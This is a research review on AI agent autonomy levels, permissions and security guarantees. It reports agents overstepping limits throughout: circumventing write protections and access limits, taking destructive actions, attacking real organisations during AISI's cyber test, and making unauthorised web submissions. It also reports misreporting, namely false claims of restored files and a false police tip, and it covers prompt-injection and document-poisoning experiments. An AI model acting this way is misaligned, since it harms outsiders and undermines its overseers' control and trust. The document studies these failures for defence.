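In one session, a user asked how feasible a change would be, and DeepSeek V4 Pro replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

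Most of the overreach was mild. The models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 on an overeagerness scale from 1 to 10. The rate for questions includes edits to comments and notes, which a human checker hadn't thought worth counting. The rate for the colleague's login may be too low because the agent never came across the login in some sessions.

The results for the write-protected file are harder to interpret, because an agent could reasonably take the error for a fault that needed fixing. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those sessions with a written project rule against changing protected files. The rate fell to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of them, it called the rule a "hard constraint" and then looked for a way around it. A written rule is clearly worth including, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will leave protected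 files unchanged. The file protection didn't guarantee this either, because the agents' existing permissions often let them remove the protection.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 user-reported issues from the public repositories of 13 coding models and tools, used language models to narrow them to 789, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. They rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity. Destructive operations appeared in 134 reports, circumvention of explicit access limits in 100, and false claims about what the agent had done in 86, with some reports in more than one category. In one report, a developer told the agent to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway and later claimed to have restored it.

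These counts show that serious overreach happens in ordinary work, but they can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions went well, and people are more likely to report a deleted project than a small unwanted edit. They also include cases that a list of permitted actions would not have stopped. One developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose an expensive database, and six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400 instead of about $30. The developer had authorized the agent to create a database, so only a spending limit would have caught the problem.

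### The incidents of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported the most serious public case. Its *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding protected data, on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

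In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceived people to try to get it approved. A maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

No agent had escaped its sandbox. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It hadn't told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. The agents were therefore permitted to access the open internet, and the expectation that they would stay within the simulated network was largely unwritten. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the intended scope. But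 agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this is a poor estimate of how often such behaviour occurs, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. That agent also left accounts and messages that later agents found and used. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The institute is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

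Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls the AISI case an authority failure, in which an agent exceeds its task using access it already has. In a containment failure, the agent gains new access by defeating a control. A stronger sandbox helps against containment failures but would not have helped AISI, which had granted the access itself.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases of both kinds. It lists four types of behaviour by Anthropic's model Claude, which submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that a site had restricted, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching pages. Only submitting the form required no more than ordinary web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.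 Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

*Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during a test, and that nobody noticed for two months. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This narrows the models' permissions, so it works regardless of how well they follow instructions.

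An agent can exceed its task because its instructions are wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model that believed them had some reason to treat every system it could reach as part of the exercise. Closing the network connection would have helped, but better obedience might not have.

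Such errors seem common enough to plan for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a later check of the company's own tests found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

### When one agent hands work to another

Delegation between agents can widen the gap between permission and authorization. Suppose the mail assistant asks a separate file agent to find the March invoice. If the file agent runs under a company-wide service account, it can open every employee's files, even though the request was for one invoice.

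Bhushan, a practitioner, recommends that authority should never grow as work passes from one agent or tool to the next, and should normally shrink. The file agent might receive a credential that expires in minutes and opens only the invoices folder. If the service that issues credentials enforces this rule, and the agents hold no other credentials, no later agent can do anything the user's original grant didn't allow. Bhushan reports no test of the rule, and it gives little protection if the original grant was broad.

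Agents with narrow credentials can still cause harm together. Suppose the file agent can read private files but can't send anything, while the mail assistant can send mail but can't open files. If the file agent passes a document's text to the mail assistant, the mail assistant can send it to the wrong person without either agent exceeding its own permissions. Kanchi cites a proof by Pandey and colleagues that authorizing each action separately doesn't guarantee that the combination is authorized. To catch this, the harness has to track data as it moves between agents, for example with the labels used in information-flow control.

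### What injection defences miss

Filters for hostile text can't catch an agent that oversteps on its own, because there is no hostile text to find. Information-flow control can also miss overreach. When the planner's context is trusted, it allows a badly judged deletion, just as it allows a message to the wrong accountant. Dongol's proofs have the same gap, because an agent counts as secure if the reference agent would have overstepped in the same way.

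Limits on tools and credentials also constrain an agent that nobody is attacking. A guarantee that holds when an attacker controls everything the model writes also holds when the model makes its own mistakes. For example, an assistant that has no way to send mail can't send a malicious message or an ill-judged one. The guarantee still assumes, among other things, that nobody has broken into the machine the agent runs on. The software flaw in Anthropic's October report shows that the agent itself may threaten that assumption.

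An autonomy level defined by an agent's intended behaviour describes *D*, its assignment, but only *P*, its enforced permissions, limits the worst case. A level therefore supports a guarantee only when the permissions are as narrow as the behaviour it describes. If AISI had used Reavis's scale, its agents might have seemed to fit level 3, acting freely inside a boundary formed by the simulated network. But the network controls didn't enforce that boundary, so the rating would have provided no guarantee.

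### What narrow permissions cost

One objection to narrow permissions is that they make agents less useful. AISI gave its agents internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions. Narrow access can also cause mistakes by leaving an agent with partial information. If the mail assistant can read only the printing firm's messages while it handles the invoice, it will miss the accountant's message yesterday giving a new address.

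This objection is stronger for reading than for acting. The assistant may need to search the whole mailbox to find the right address, but it doesn't need permission to delete the mailbox or write to every contact. The developer can give the assistant broad read access and limit sending to one attachment and one confirmed recipient. Broad read access still supplies the private data in Willison's lethal trifecta.

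In Kanchi's incident simulation, narrower permissions made the agents more useful. Both agents finished their work in all 40 runs with the monitor, compared with 16 for Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek without it. The test conditions favored the monitor, because ownership was clear and the schedule left time for both. In a separate demonstration, the judging model blocked a helpful action on the other agent's incident. Real teams sometimes depend on such help, such as when an engineer stops a colleague's faulty release at night.

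A developer can allow for this by letting the agent ask the resource's owner for temporary permission to take one action. The owner then has to judge the request, with all the weaknesses of human approval. The harness should also explain the refusal that leads to the request. In Lim and Neo's audits, agents often treated a bare error message as a problem to fix, and two of the three models stopped once they had a written rule. The harness can state the rule and name the person to ask, but it has to keep blocking the action even if the agent ignores the explanation.

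## Does risk jump at particular levels of delegation?

Numbered levels suggest that something important changes at each boundary. Delegation is everything a person hands over to an agent, including its tools and the freedom to use them without asking. Risk jumps if one small change in delegation, such as adding a tool or dropping an approval prompt, causes a large change in expected harm while the model, task, data and attackers stay the same. Expected harm is the chance of each bad outcome times its cost, added up over all the outcomes:

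*H* = Σ *pᵢcᵢ*

How much risk must change to count as a jump is a matter of judgement. A factor of ten is a reasonable minimum, since swapping one model for another can easily change attack rates severalfold.

Risk can rise steeply without jumping at any particular boundary. A mail assistant that reads ten times as many messages may be hijacked up to ten times as often, but each message adds about as much risk as the one before. Risk also doesn't necessarily jump when a system changes in kind. When a system moves from fixed branches to a free loop, its designer can no longer check every path, but losing that ability doesn't by itself make more attacks succeed.

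Adjacent levels in published scales often differ in several ways at once. On the scale in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, agents at level A2 work through multi-step tasks with periodic human checkpoints, while agents at A3 change live systems and delegate subtasks under standing authority. If harm rose sharply between the two levels, nobody could tell which difference had caused it.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) shows how misleading a comparison of levels can be. In a public contest, people tried to trick a simulated bank's payment agent into breaking its rules, which differed by level. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 models. With no check outside the model, the agent requested a payment in 0.1% of replays at Level 3 and 79.4% at Level 4. But each level had its own attacks, and the Level 4 agent had instructions to process documented payments to an approved recipient. Across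 Levels 2 to 4, 99.4% of the requests named an approved recipient, so most of the apparent jump consists of payment requests that the rules allowed.

### The proposed thresholds

Six boundaries recur in the scales and threat models, although not everyone who draws one claims that risk jumps there:

- **From advising to acting.** AWS draws this line between Scopes 1 and 2, and Reavis draws it between levels 0 and 1.
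- **From approved to unapproved action.** This is the line between AWS's Scopes 2 and 3, and between Reavis's levels 2 and 3.
- **From branches to loops.** NVIDIA puts this between its levels 2 and 3.
- **From two risky properties to three.** Meta's Rule of Two requires supervision once an agent combines untrusted input, private data and the ability to act.
- **From running on request to running unasked.** *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* argues that background runs expose an agent to outside content that its user never asked it to read.
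- **From one agent to several.** *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) argues that systems of several agents bring "qualitatively different risks".

### Two thresholds in the mail assistant

Suppose the mail assistant can read the inbox and search private files, has no web access, and shows its answers as plain text. Each hostile email has a 1% chance of hijacking it. If it has no send tool, a hijacked assistant can at worst write a false summary, which costs the user $100 in wasted time. Adding a send tool lets it mail the user's private files to a stranger, at a cost of $50,000.

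If the user has to approve each message, the attack also needs a careless "yes". In Yan's study, people who decided on every action approved about 40% of the requests that went beyond the task. Multiplying the chance of a hijack by the worst permitted outcome gives a rough upper estimate of the harm from one hostile email:

| Set-up | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| No send tool | 1% × $100 | $1 |
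| Send tool, with approval | 1% × 40% × $50,000 | $200 |
| Send tool, no approval | 1% × $50,000 | $500 |

Adding the send tool multiplies the expected harm by 200 even with approval, while removing approval multiplies it by only a further 2.5. The chance of a hijack cancels out of both ratios, so a model that is a hundred times harder to fool would make all three set-ups safer but leave both ratios unchanged.

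If *a* is the share of bad requests that the user approves, removing the approval step multiplies the harm by 1/*a*, so the increase is larger when the user catches more bad requests. The factor reaches ten only if the user catches at least nine in ten. In the studies of human approval, people caught between about one in twenty and three in four, which gives a factor between 1.05 and about 4.

The factor of 200 depends heavily on the $100. If a false summary always got the user to pay a forged invoice for $20,000, the harm without a send tool would also be $200 and the jump would disappear. Most of the jump would also disappear if the harness let the assistant send mail only to the accountant. The jump from advising to acting comes from the difference between the worst outcomes at the two levels, and you can't tell how large that difference is from the name of the level.

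### Adding and removing permissions

The largest experiment on this gap is Uchibeke's main comparison, which changed only what happened after the model requested a payment. In one version, the payment went straight through. In the other, ordinary code first checked the request against a list of permitted recipients and limits. At Levels 2 to 4, where the rules allowed only some recipients, 68,970 replays ran both ways with the same model and attack.

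Without the check, 105 of these replays sent money to a forbidden recipient, and with it none did. The models requested payments about equally often in both versions (25,362 replays against 25,420), and payments to approved recipients still went through. The check therefore didn't work by making the models more cautious or by blocking all payments.

The replays aren't independent, because participants often tried the same trick many times. Across all the replays at these levels, including the unmatched ones, the forbidden payments came from 24 of 790 contest sessions, and one session accounted for nearly half of the payments. The failure rate per session was 3% without the check and, at 95% confidence, at most 0.38% with it. Even at that upper limit, the rate fell about eightfold. The true rate with the check should be zero as long as the list is right and every payment passes through the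 check, because the code refuses every recipient who isn't on the list.

The check made such a difference because it compared the actual recipient with the list and did not use the conversation. Some participants pasted in a fake receipt stating that the bank had already verified the recipient. The receipt fooled half of the models at least once, but it could not affect the check.

Uchibeke works for the company behind the specification that the check implements, but the outcome is a simple count of executed transfers and the data are public. A more important limitation is that the experiment covers only payments, and even without the check only about one matched replay in 660 reached a forbidden recipient. Removing an enforced limit can make risk jump in relative terms while the absolute rate stays low.

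In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested four risks using a GPT-5.1 agent that could read and write files, run shell commands, make web requests and start a software pipeline. For each risk, Goel ran the agent ten times without protection and ten times with one fix, and counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the intended task.

| Risk | Fix | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after |
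|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the shell when the file tools would do | Allow only listed tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The agent follows instructions hidden in project files | Filter the content | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The agent's commands reach secrets in its environment | Remove the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A pipeline script sends secrets out | Check scripts against a policy | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

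Only the last two differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. With ten runs each, Fisher's exact test gives *p*-values of about 0.09 for the first difference and 0.14 for the second. Zero failures in ten runs is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%. Two of the zeros were guaranteed, however, because the agent had no shell to use in one case and there were no secrets to leak in the other.

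Goel presents the experiment as an illustration, which seems right. Each fix was tested only against the risk it was designed for, so we can't use the results to rank the fixes or locate a threshold on a scale. Removing something from the agent, or checking what it was about to run, stopped the harm in these runs, while filtering what it read left half of the attacks working. On this point, the results agree with Uchibeke's. In NetInjectBench, too, blocking a dangerous tool stopped only the attacks that needed that tool.

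Meta sets its threshold at the third property. For the theft of private data, that threshold follows from logic, because such a theft needs all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Adding the missing part raises the chance of theft from zero to above zero. The same send tool therefore causes a jump in risk for an assistant that already reads strangers' mail and private files, but not for one that sees only public documents. A scale that gives the send tool a fixed number of points misses this difference. Goel's removal of the secrets comes close to testing the threshold, because it took away the private data without changing the tools.

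### Changing the oversight

In Yan's study, groups of people supervised the same actions in different ways, and the share of overreaching actions that ran differed between groups by at most a factor of 1.5. Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that set rules in advance.

No group worked without any oversight. If one had, all of the overreaching actions would have run, because Yan had scripted them. That is 2.5 times as many as ran with approval of each action. For the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study, the equivalent factor would be less than 1.2. These experiments show that human approval has a real effect, but they do not show a jump in risk when it is removed.

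A clearer request may matter more than the choice of reviewer. When Yang and colleagues added the limits to their vague requests and reran the three coding agents, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, compared with 143 before. By the 3/*n* bound, the true rate could still be nearly 1%. The drop was still larger than any produced by changing the reviewer in Yan's study, and the agents' autonomy level stayed the same.

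### Longer runs and unprompted runs

The closest experiment to a test of the step from branches to loops varies only how long the loop may run.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gave GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks, each built around a chain of three tools, and hid an attacker's instruction in the output of one tool. When the instruction was in the first tool's output, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs with a limit of three turns, 60% with five and 65% with seven. It succeeded in 20% of runs when the instruction was in the second tool's output and 10% when it was in the third's, whatever the turn limit.

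More than doubling the turn limit made no clear difference. But most agents finished within three steps, so they did not need the extra turns. We can infer little from this result about an agent that works for hours, where each additional step may bring in new untrusted content.

The position of the hidden instruction mattered much more:

| Position of the instruction | Runs that reached it | Runs that followed it |
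|---|---|---|
| 1st tool call | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 2nd | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 3rd | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4th | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 5th | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The fall from 12 successes to 4 is unlikely to be chance, but it happened mainly because some agents finished before they reached the instruction. Rashidi suggests that agents also become harder to divert once they are well into a task, but seven runs at each of the second and third positions are too few to tell. The instruction's position depends on which source the attacker controls, so it isn't a level of delegation.

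Changing the model had a larger effect than either setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the instructions at any position. In 9 of the 20 runs with the instruction in the first position, it called no tools, so part of its safety came from not doing the task.

There is better evidence on the step from running on request to running unasked, and the increase in risk looks modest. In the July comparison by Zhang and colleagues, scheduling the runs multiplied the complete success rate of attacks on memory by less than 1.5 on average, and by less than 4 for the worst-affected model. Reading more mail adds further risk, but that risk grows with each message instead of jumping when the developer turns on the schedule.

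Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentCanary* that some of the most damaging attacks on twelve models worked through saved state or long chains of steps. Their framework separates how an attack enters an agent from the harm it causes. This helps find weak points, but comparing entry points doesn't isolate the effect of letting an agent start by itself.

### Handing work to other agents

Handing work to a second agent produced the largest increase in any of these experiments, though the number of agents wasn't the main cause. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forgeries among genuine records of invented facts in a store of files, then asked agents questions about those facts. In Claude Code, the main agent ran on Opus 5 and either searched the files itself or had to pass the search to a sub-agent. The table shows how often the final answer repeated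 the forgery.

| Who read the files | One forged expert note | Five forged documents |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 itself | 1 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| Opus 5 as a sub-agent | 0 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Haiku 4.5 as a sub-agent | 20 of 180 | 75 of 180 |
| Haiku 4.5 working alone | 22 of 180 | 136 of 180 |

Delegating to an equal model added no errors, while delegating to a weaker one multiplied them by 20 or 75. OpenAI's Codex showed the same pattern with the forged note. It made no errors when the main model read the files, one when an equal sub-agent read them, and 44 when a weaker one did. This is a jump in risk, and it comes mainly from having a weaker model do the reading. A developer could cause much the same jump in the mail assistant by switching the whole assistant to a cheaper model, without adding any agents.

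The paper's title slightly overstates the result. With five forged documents, Haiku alone was wrong 76% of the time and the combined system 42%, so the system did better than Haiku, its weakest member. The size of the effect also depends on the forgery. One kind misled Codex's main model in 172 of 180 cases without any delegation, which left little room for a sub-agent to add errors. Wang and Mannby deliberately wrote forgeries that a careful reader could catch, so the error rates aren't typical of everyday files. In a smaller test, a warning that the files might be unreliable cut errors from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40.

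*Beyond Single-Model Injection* is right that some attacks exist only when agents exchange messages, so moving from one agent to several adds a new kind of risk. The paper reports that four defences cut successful injections in a six-agent system from 31.2% to 4.2%, but this comparison doesn't measure how risk changes between one agent and six.

Several agents can also cross Meta's threshold together even if none crosses it alone. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team in which one agent reads untrusted email, another reads private records, and both pass text to a third that can make payments. The paper's test flags an agent if it can act and both untrusted text and private data can reach it. This again follows from logic. The dangerous change may be a single new link between two agents, which levels assigned to each agent separately wouldn't reflect.

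### Claims of a general rise

Some researchers describe risk as rising smoothly rather than jumping at thresholds. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) calls loss of human control a risk that "scales with the degree of autonomy granted". That is plausible, but it is only an assertion, and the comparisons above suggest that the size of the increase depends on which part of autonomy changes.

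Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) are more explicit about the status of such claims in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They present the idea that autonomy makes failures more severe as a design rule, and say their equations are a vocabulary for comparing agents, not evidence about any deployment. Such a rule is sensible for deciding where to put safeguards, but it can't show whether or where risk jumps.

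The survey also shows why the top of the scale is hard to test. Of the 13 working systems it covers, one is a read-only assistant, seven diagnose problems with tools, and five propose or carry out limited changes. None demonstrates independently assured closed-loop control, in which an agent keeps changing a system and checking the results by itself. Six of the eight systems that only read or diagnose have evidence from real operations, while four of the five that propose or make changes were tested only in controlled settings. Any difference in failure rates between these groups could therefore reflect the gap between live networks and laboratories as well as the effect of letting agents make changes.

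## How should a level be stated and tested so that it supports a guarantee?

The published definition of a level usually doesn't specify the attacker or the enforcing mechanism, and often doesn't specify the security property either. A developer can specify these separately, as long as somebody checks that the finished agent matches the description. Researchers and government agencies have proposed several ways to do this. Most assess how an agent behaves or who is accountable for it, and few assess what an attacker could achieve.

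### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each autonomy certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The developer would store it with the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents could read it. The issuer could be a non-profit, a company or a government agency such as AISI.

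The developer gives the certifier a private copy of the working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier then runs its own unpublished tests. If the agent passes, the certifier issues the certificate. Otherwise it asks for a revised agent or a better argument. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer then has to apply again, though a minor update might get a faster review.

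Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's level. A person or a second AI stands by to help the agent with a set of tasks, and the tester sets the success rate the agent must reach.

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches the required rate, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the helper approves or rejects its actions, as a level 4 user would. The next round adds advice and preferences, as at level 3. The help increases each round until the agent reaches the required rate.
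3. The tester reads the log of the helper's involvement and assigns the matching level.

A level 1 agent would need five rounds, so the tester may start at the level they expect and adjust from there.

This procedure finds the least help an agent needs to do its job, which depends heavily on how good the model is. Suppose the required completion rate is 80%, and a mail assistant that can send mail without approval completes 90% of its tasks alone, which puts it at level 5. The developer then switches to a cheaper model, which completes 60% alone, 70% when the user answers yes-or-no questions, and 85% when the user also gives advice. The assistant is now at level 3. Its tools and credentials haven't changed, so a stranger who hijacks it can still send the user's files anywhere, and the cheaper model is probably easier to hijack. A careful certifier might refuse a level 3 certificate because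 nothing stops the assistant from acting alone, but the assisted evaluation wouldn't reveal this.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a level 3 autonomy case could support an argument that an agent is safe for high-stakes work, because the agent will consult its user before acting. The agent may well do this in tests on ordinary tasks, but a hostile email could cause it to act without consulting the user. They also regard reading an agent's code as only a preliminary check, because code doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact. For a security guarantee, the code matters more, because it shows what the harness enforces.

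### Authority that depends on current evidence

A certificate describes an agent as it was when the certifier tested it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes software that keeps checking whether the evidence behind an agent's authority still applies, and reduces the authority if it doesn't. The prototype controls a trading agent and uses five levels, which Shajari doesn't present as universal. They are unrelated to ExxonMobil's A1 to A5. The last column below applies Shajari's levels to the mail assistant.

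| Level | What the trading agent may do | Equivalent for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Observe only | Watch the inbox without summarizing or suggesting anything |
| A1 | Analyse, recommend and propose | Draft a message for the user to send |
| A2 | Act after a person or an equivalent outside check confirms | Send a message once the user approves it |
| A3 | Act alone within set limits | Send to a fixed list of recipients |
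| A4 | Act alone and delegate limited authority | Also hand a file search to another agent |

The agent's owner sets a ceiling on its authority. In Shajari's sample configuration, the ceiling is A3 with orders of up to $30,000, and a person has to approve any order above $20,000. The software then works out how much of that authority the evidence justifies. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

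Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *Xₜ*)

where *Xₜ* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Roughly, a test report is valid if it is genuine and in date, and applicable if current conditions match the ones it covers.

One sample report covers only model version M1, in normal or moderately disturbed markets, with price data no more than 30 seconds old. If the developer replaces M1 with M2, the report is still genuine but no longer applies, so the claims that relied on it are unsupported. A sample rule then lowers the agent to A1, where it can only propose orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. A market crash could have the same effect even if nobody had changed the agent.

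Authority can also change while an action is waiting. Suppose the software authorizes an order and queues it, and the agent's trading limit then falls. Each change in authority gets a new version number, so the order carries number 41 while the current number is 42, and the gateway in front of the broker rejects the order. The mail assistant needs a similar check if a message can wait in an outbox while the user removes the recipient from the approved list.

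Shajari supports these claims with 73 automated tests, some of them on a trading program with a simulated broker. The software reduced and restored authority as intended and rejected outdated orders. But Shajari designed the scenarios, has patent applications pending on related methods, and didn't test the system against an attacker. The design depends on the agent being unable to alter the policy or bypass the gateway. If no monitor detects a change in conditions, the agent keeps its old authority. Shajari also warns that an agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test. An attacker could also attack availability by triggering false alarms that keep cutting the agent's authority, Shajari warns.

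The evidence in such a system may be a measured attack rate. If a good test record raises the mail assistant to A3, an attacker with a new attack method gets everything A3 allows. The gateway and the ceiling provide the guarantee, while the evidence only determines how much of the permitted authority the agent has at a given time.

### A record with an owner and an end date

A simpler approach is to keep a table with one row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes would be serious. Each row sets a separate level for each kind of action. For example, the mail assistant might read mail without asking, send it only with approval, and never delete it. The row also names the person responsible for the workflow, and lists the points where someone must approve an action or can undo it and the harm that could still happen. Finally, it includes the events that reopen the decision and an end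 date. If that person doesn't renew the row in time, the agent goes back to asking before every action.

An end date and a named owner help people remember to withdraw standing authority. But the row only records what the organisation has authorized. Someone has to translate it into settings that software enforces, and check periodically that the settings match the row. An owner could also fill in every column without naming an attacker or a security property.

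### What official bodies ask for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the guidance, and one of them, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), announced it on May 1. Taken literally, the advice rules out most forms of the mail assistant, because an ordinary inbox is sensitive.

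Some of the agencies' advice would directly strengthen a guarantee. They want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. This answers a question Feng and colleagues left open at level 4. The agencies also want the system to check authorization at every request. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only at startup. An attacker later takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on the old permission while the attacker reaches account-management functions.

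They recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in stages, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. They don't define the stages, so a developer has to choose a scale or write one.

The guidance is less helpful in distinguishing enforcement from good behaviour. It recommends short-lived credentials and lists of permitted tools, which can support a guarantee. It also recommends filters for prompt injection, trust scores and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. The filters and the second agent can only lower the attack rate, so a developer who adopted only those would be following part of the advice but would have no guarantee.

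The agencies write that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and that the resulting gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until methods improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more specific requirements, in the form of overlays to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An overlay adapts those controls to a particular technology, as NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains. NIST plans to cover single agents and groups of agents, so it divides agents by number rather than by autonomy. ExecutiveGov, a news site, reports that one example in NIST's concept paper is a workplace assistant that creates calendar entries, which is similar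 to the mail assistant.

NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, has only the concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January 2026. NIST last updated the page on October 20, 2026, to rename the project, because an executive order now requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In the outline, NIST (2026) puts agents in the last of five volumes and expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It planned to release drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026, but the page lists neither.

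Each entry in the outline lists a control, such as least privilege, along with its assumptions and the type of attack it addresses. This covers much of what a guarantee needs, but the entries have no separate field for the property the control should secure or for test results.

Bank regulators are also asking for documentation. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, has a framework for bank examiners that covers permitted use, human review, testing and risk tiers for agents.

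### A statement for four mail assistants

A developer can state everything a guarantee needs in nine entries: what triggers the agent, what it can read, what it can do, who reviews its actions, the property claimed, the attacker assumed, the mechanism that enforces the property, the test evidence, and what would void the statement. None of these proposals combines all nine. The developer can still put a level at the top of the statement as a short label.

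The attacker entry should state what the attacker can reach or control, because "prompt injection" names only a technique. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft from November 9, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and these headings would work well here. The attacker may also be a user. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. A company that shares one mail assistant among its staff should therefore decide whether its statement covers attacks by employees.

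The table gives the nine entries, with invented test results, for four versions of the mail assistant, each with a single user. None can open web pages, and all show their answers as plain text. The attacker can write to the inbox and the files, and controls everything the model writes, but hasn't broken into the servers or the harness.

| Entry | On request, reads only | On a schedule, reads only | On request, sends with approval | On a schedule, sends alone |
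|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The user's request | A timer, every half hour | The user's request | A timer, every half hour |
| Readable data | Inbox and private files | Inbox, private files and its own notes | Inbox and private files | Inbox and the invoices folder |
| Possible actions | Show an answer | Show a summary and save notes | Send a message to anyone | Send to ten fixed addresses until March 31 |
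| Reviewer | The user, who reads the answer | The user, who reads the summaries later | The user, who accepts or refuses each message | Nobody beforehand; the user reads a weekly log |
| Property claimed | The assistant changes no mail or files and sends nothing | The same, and its notes never enter the user's own sessions automatically | No message leaves until the user accepts its exact text, attachments and recipients | No mail goes to other addresses or after the end date, and no file outside the folder leaves |
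| Attacker assumed | Any outsider | Any outsider, including one whose text is already in the notes | Any outsider | Any outsider who doesn't control one of the ten accounts |
| Enforcing mechanism | Mail and file servers issue read-only credentials | The same, and user sessions have no access to the notes | The harness builds the prompt from the call and sends only what it displayed | The mail server checks recipients and dates; the file server opens one folder |
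| Test evidence | Servers refused every forbidden request; attackers falsified 9 of 60 answers | The same refusals, and no notes crossed over; attackers falsified 14 of 60 summaries | The harness sent nothing the user hadn't accepted; users accepted 11 of 40 harmful messages | Servers refused every forbidden request; the accountant received a forged invoice in 6 of 60 scenarios |
| What voids it | Broader credentials | Broader credentials, or a file that both kinds of session use | A rule that accepts messages automatically, or a second way to send | Broader credentials, or an address list that the assistant can edit |

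A web tool, or a display that loads images, would void all four statements until the developer had assessed the new route.

The test evidence entry includes refusals, which show whether the claimed property holds, and attack rates, which measure harm that the statement doesn't rule out, such as false answers. A buyer who reads only the refusals might expect more protection than the assistant offers. For example, the version that asks for approval keeps its stated property even when the user approves a message that sends a tax return to a stranger.

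### Testing the limits with the model assumed hijacked

The first test doesn't need a convincing hostile email. The tester replaces the model with a script that directly requests forbidden actions, as a completely hijacked model could. For the assistant that sends alone on a schedule, the script might try:

- sending to an eleventh address, openly or as a hidden copy
- attaching a file from another folder
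- sending a message after March 31, including one that was already in the queue
- creating a calendar invitation, if that makes the server send mail to the guests
- adding a forwarding rule to the mailbox, or an entry to the address list

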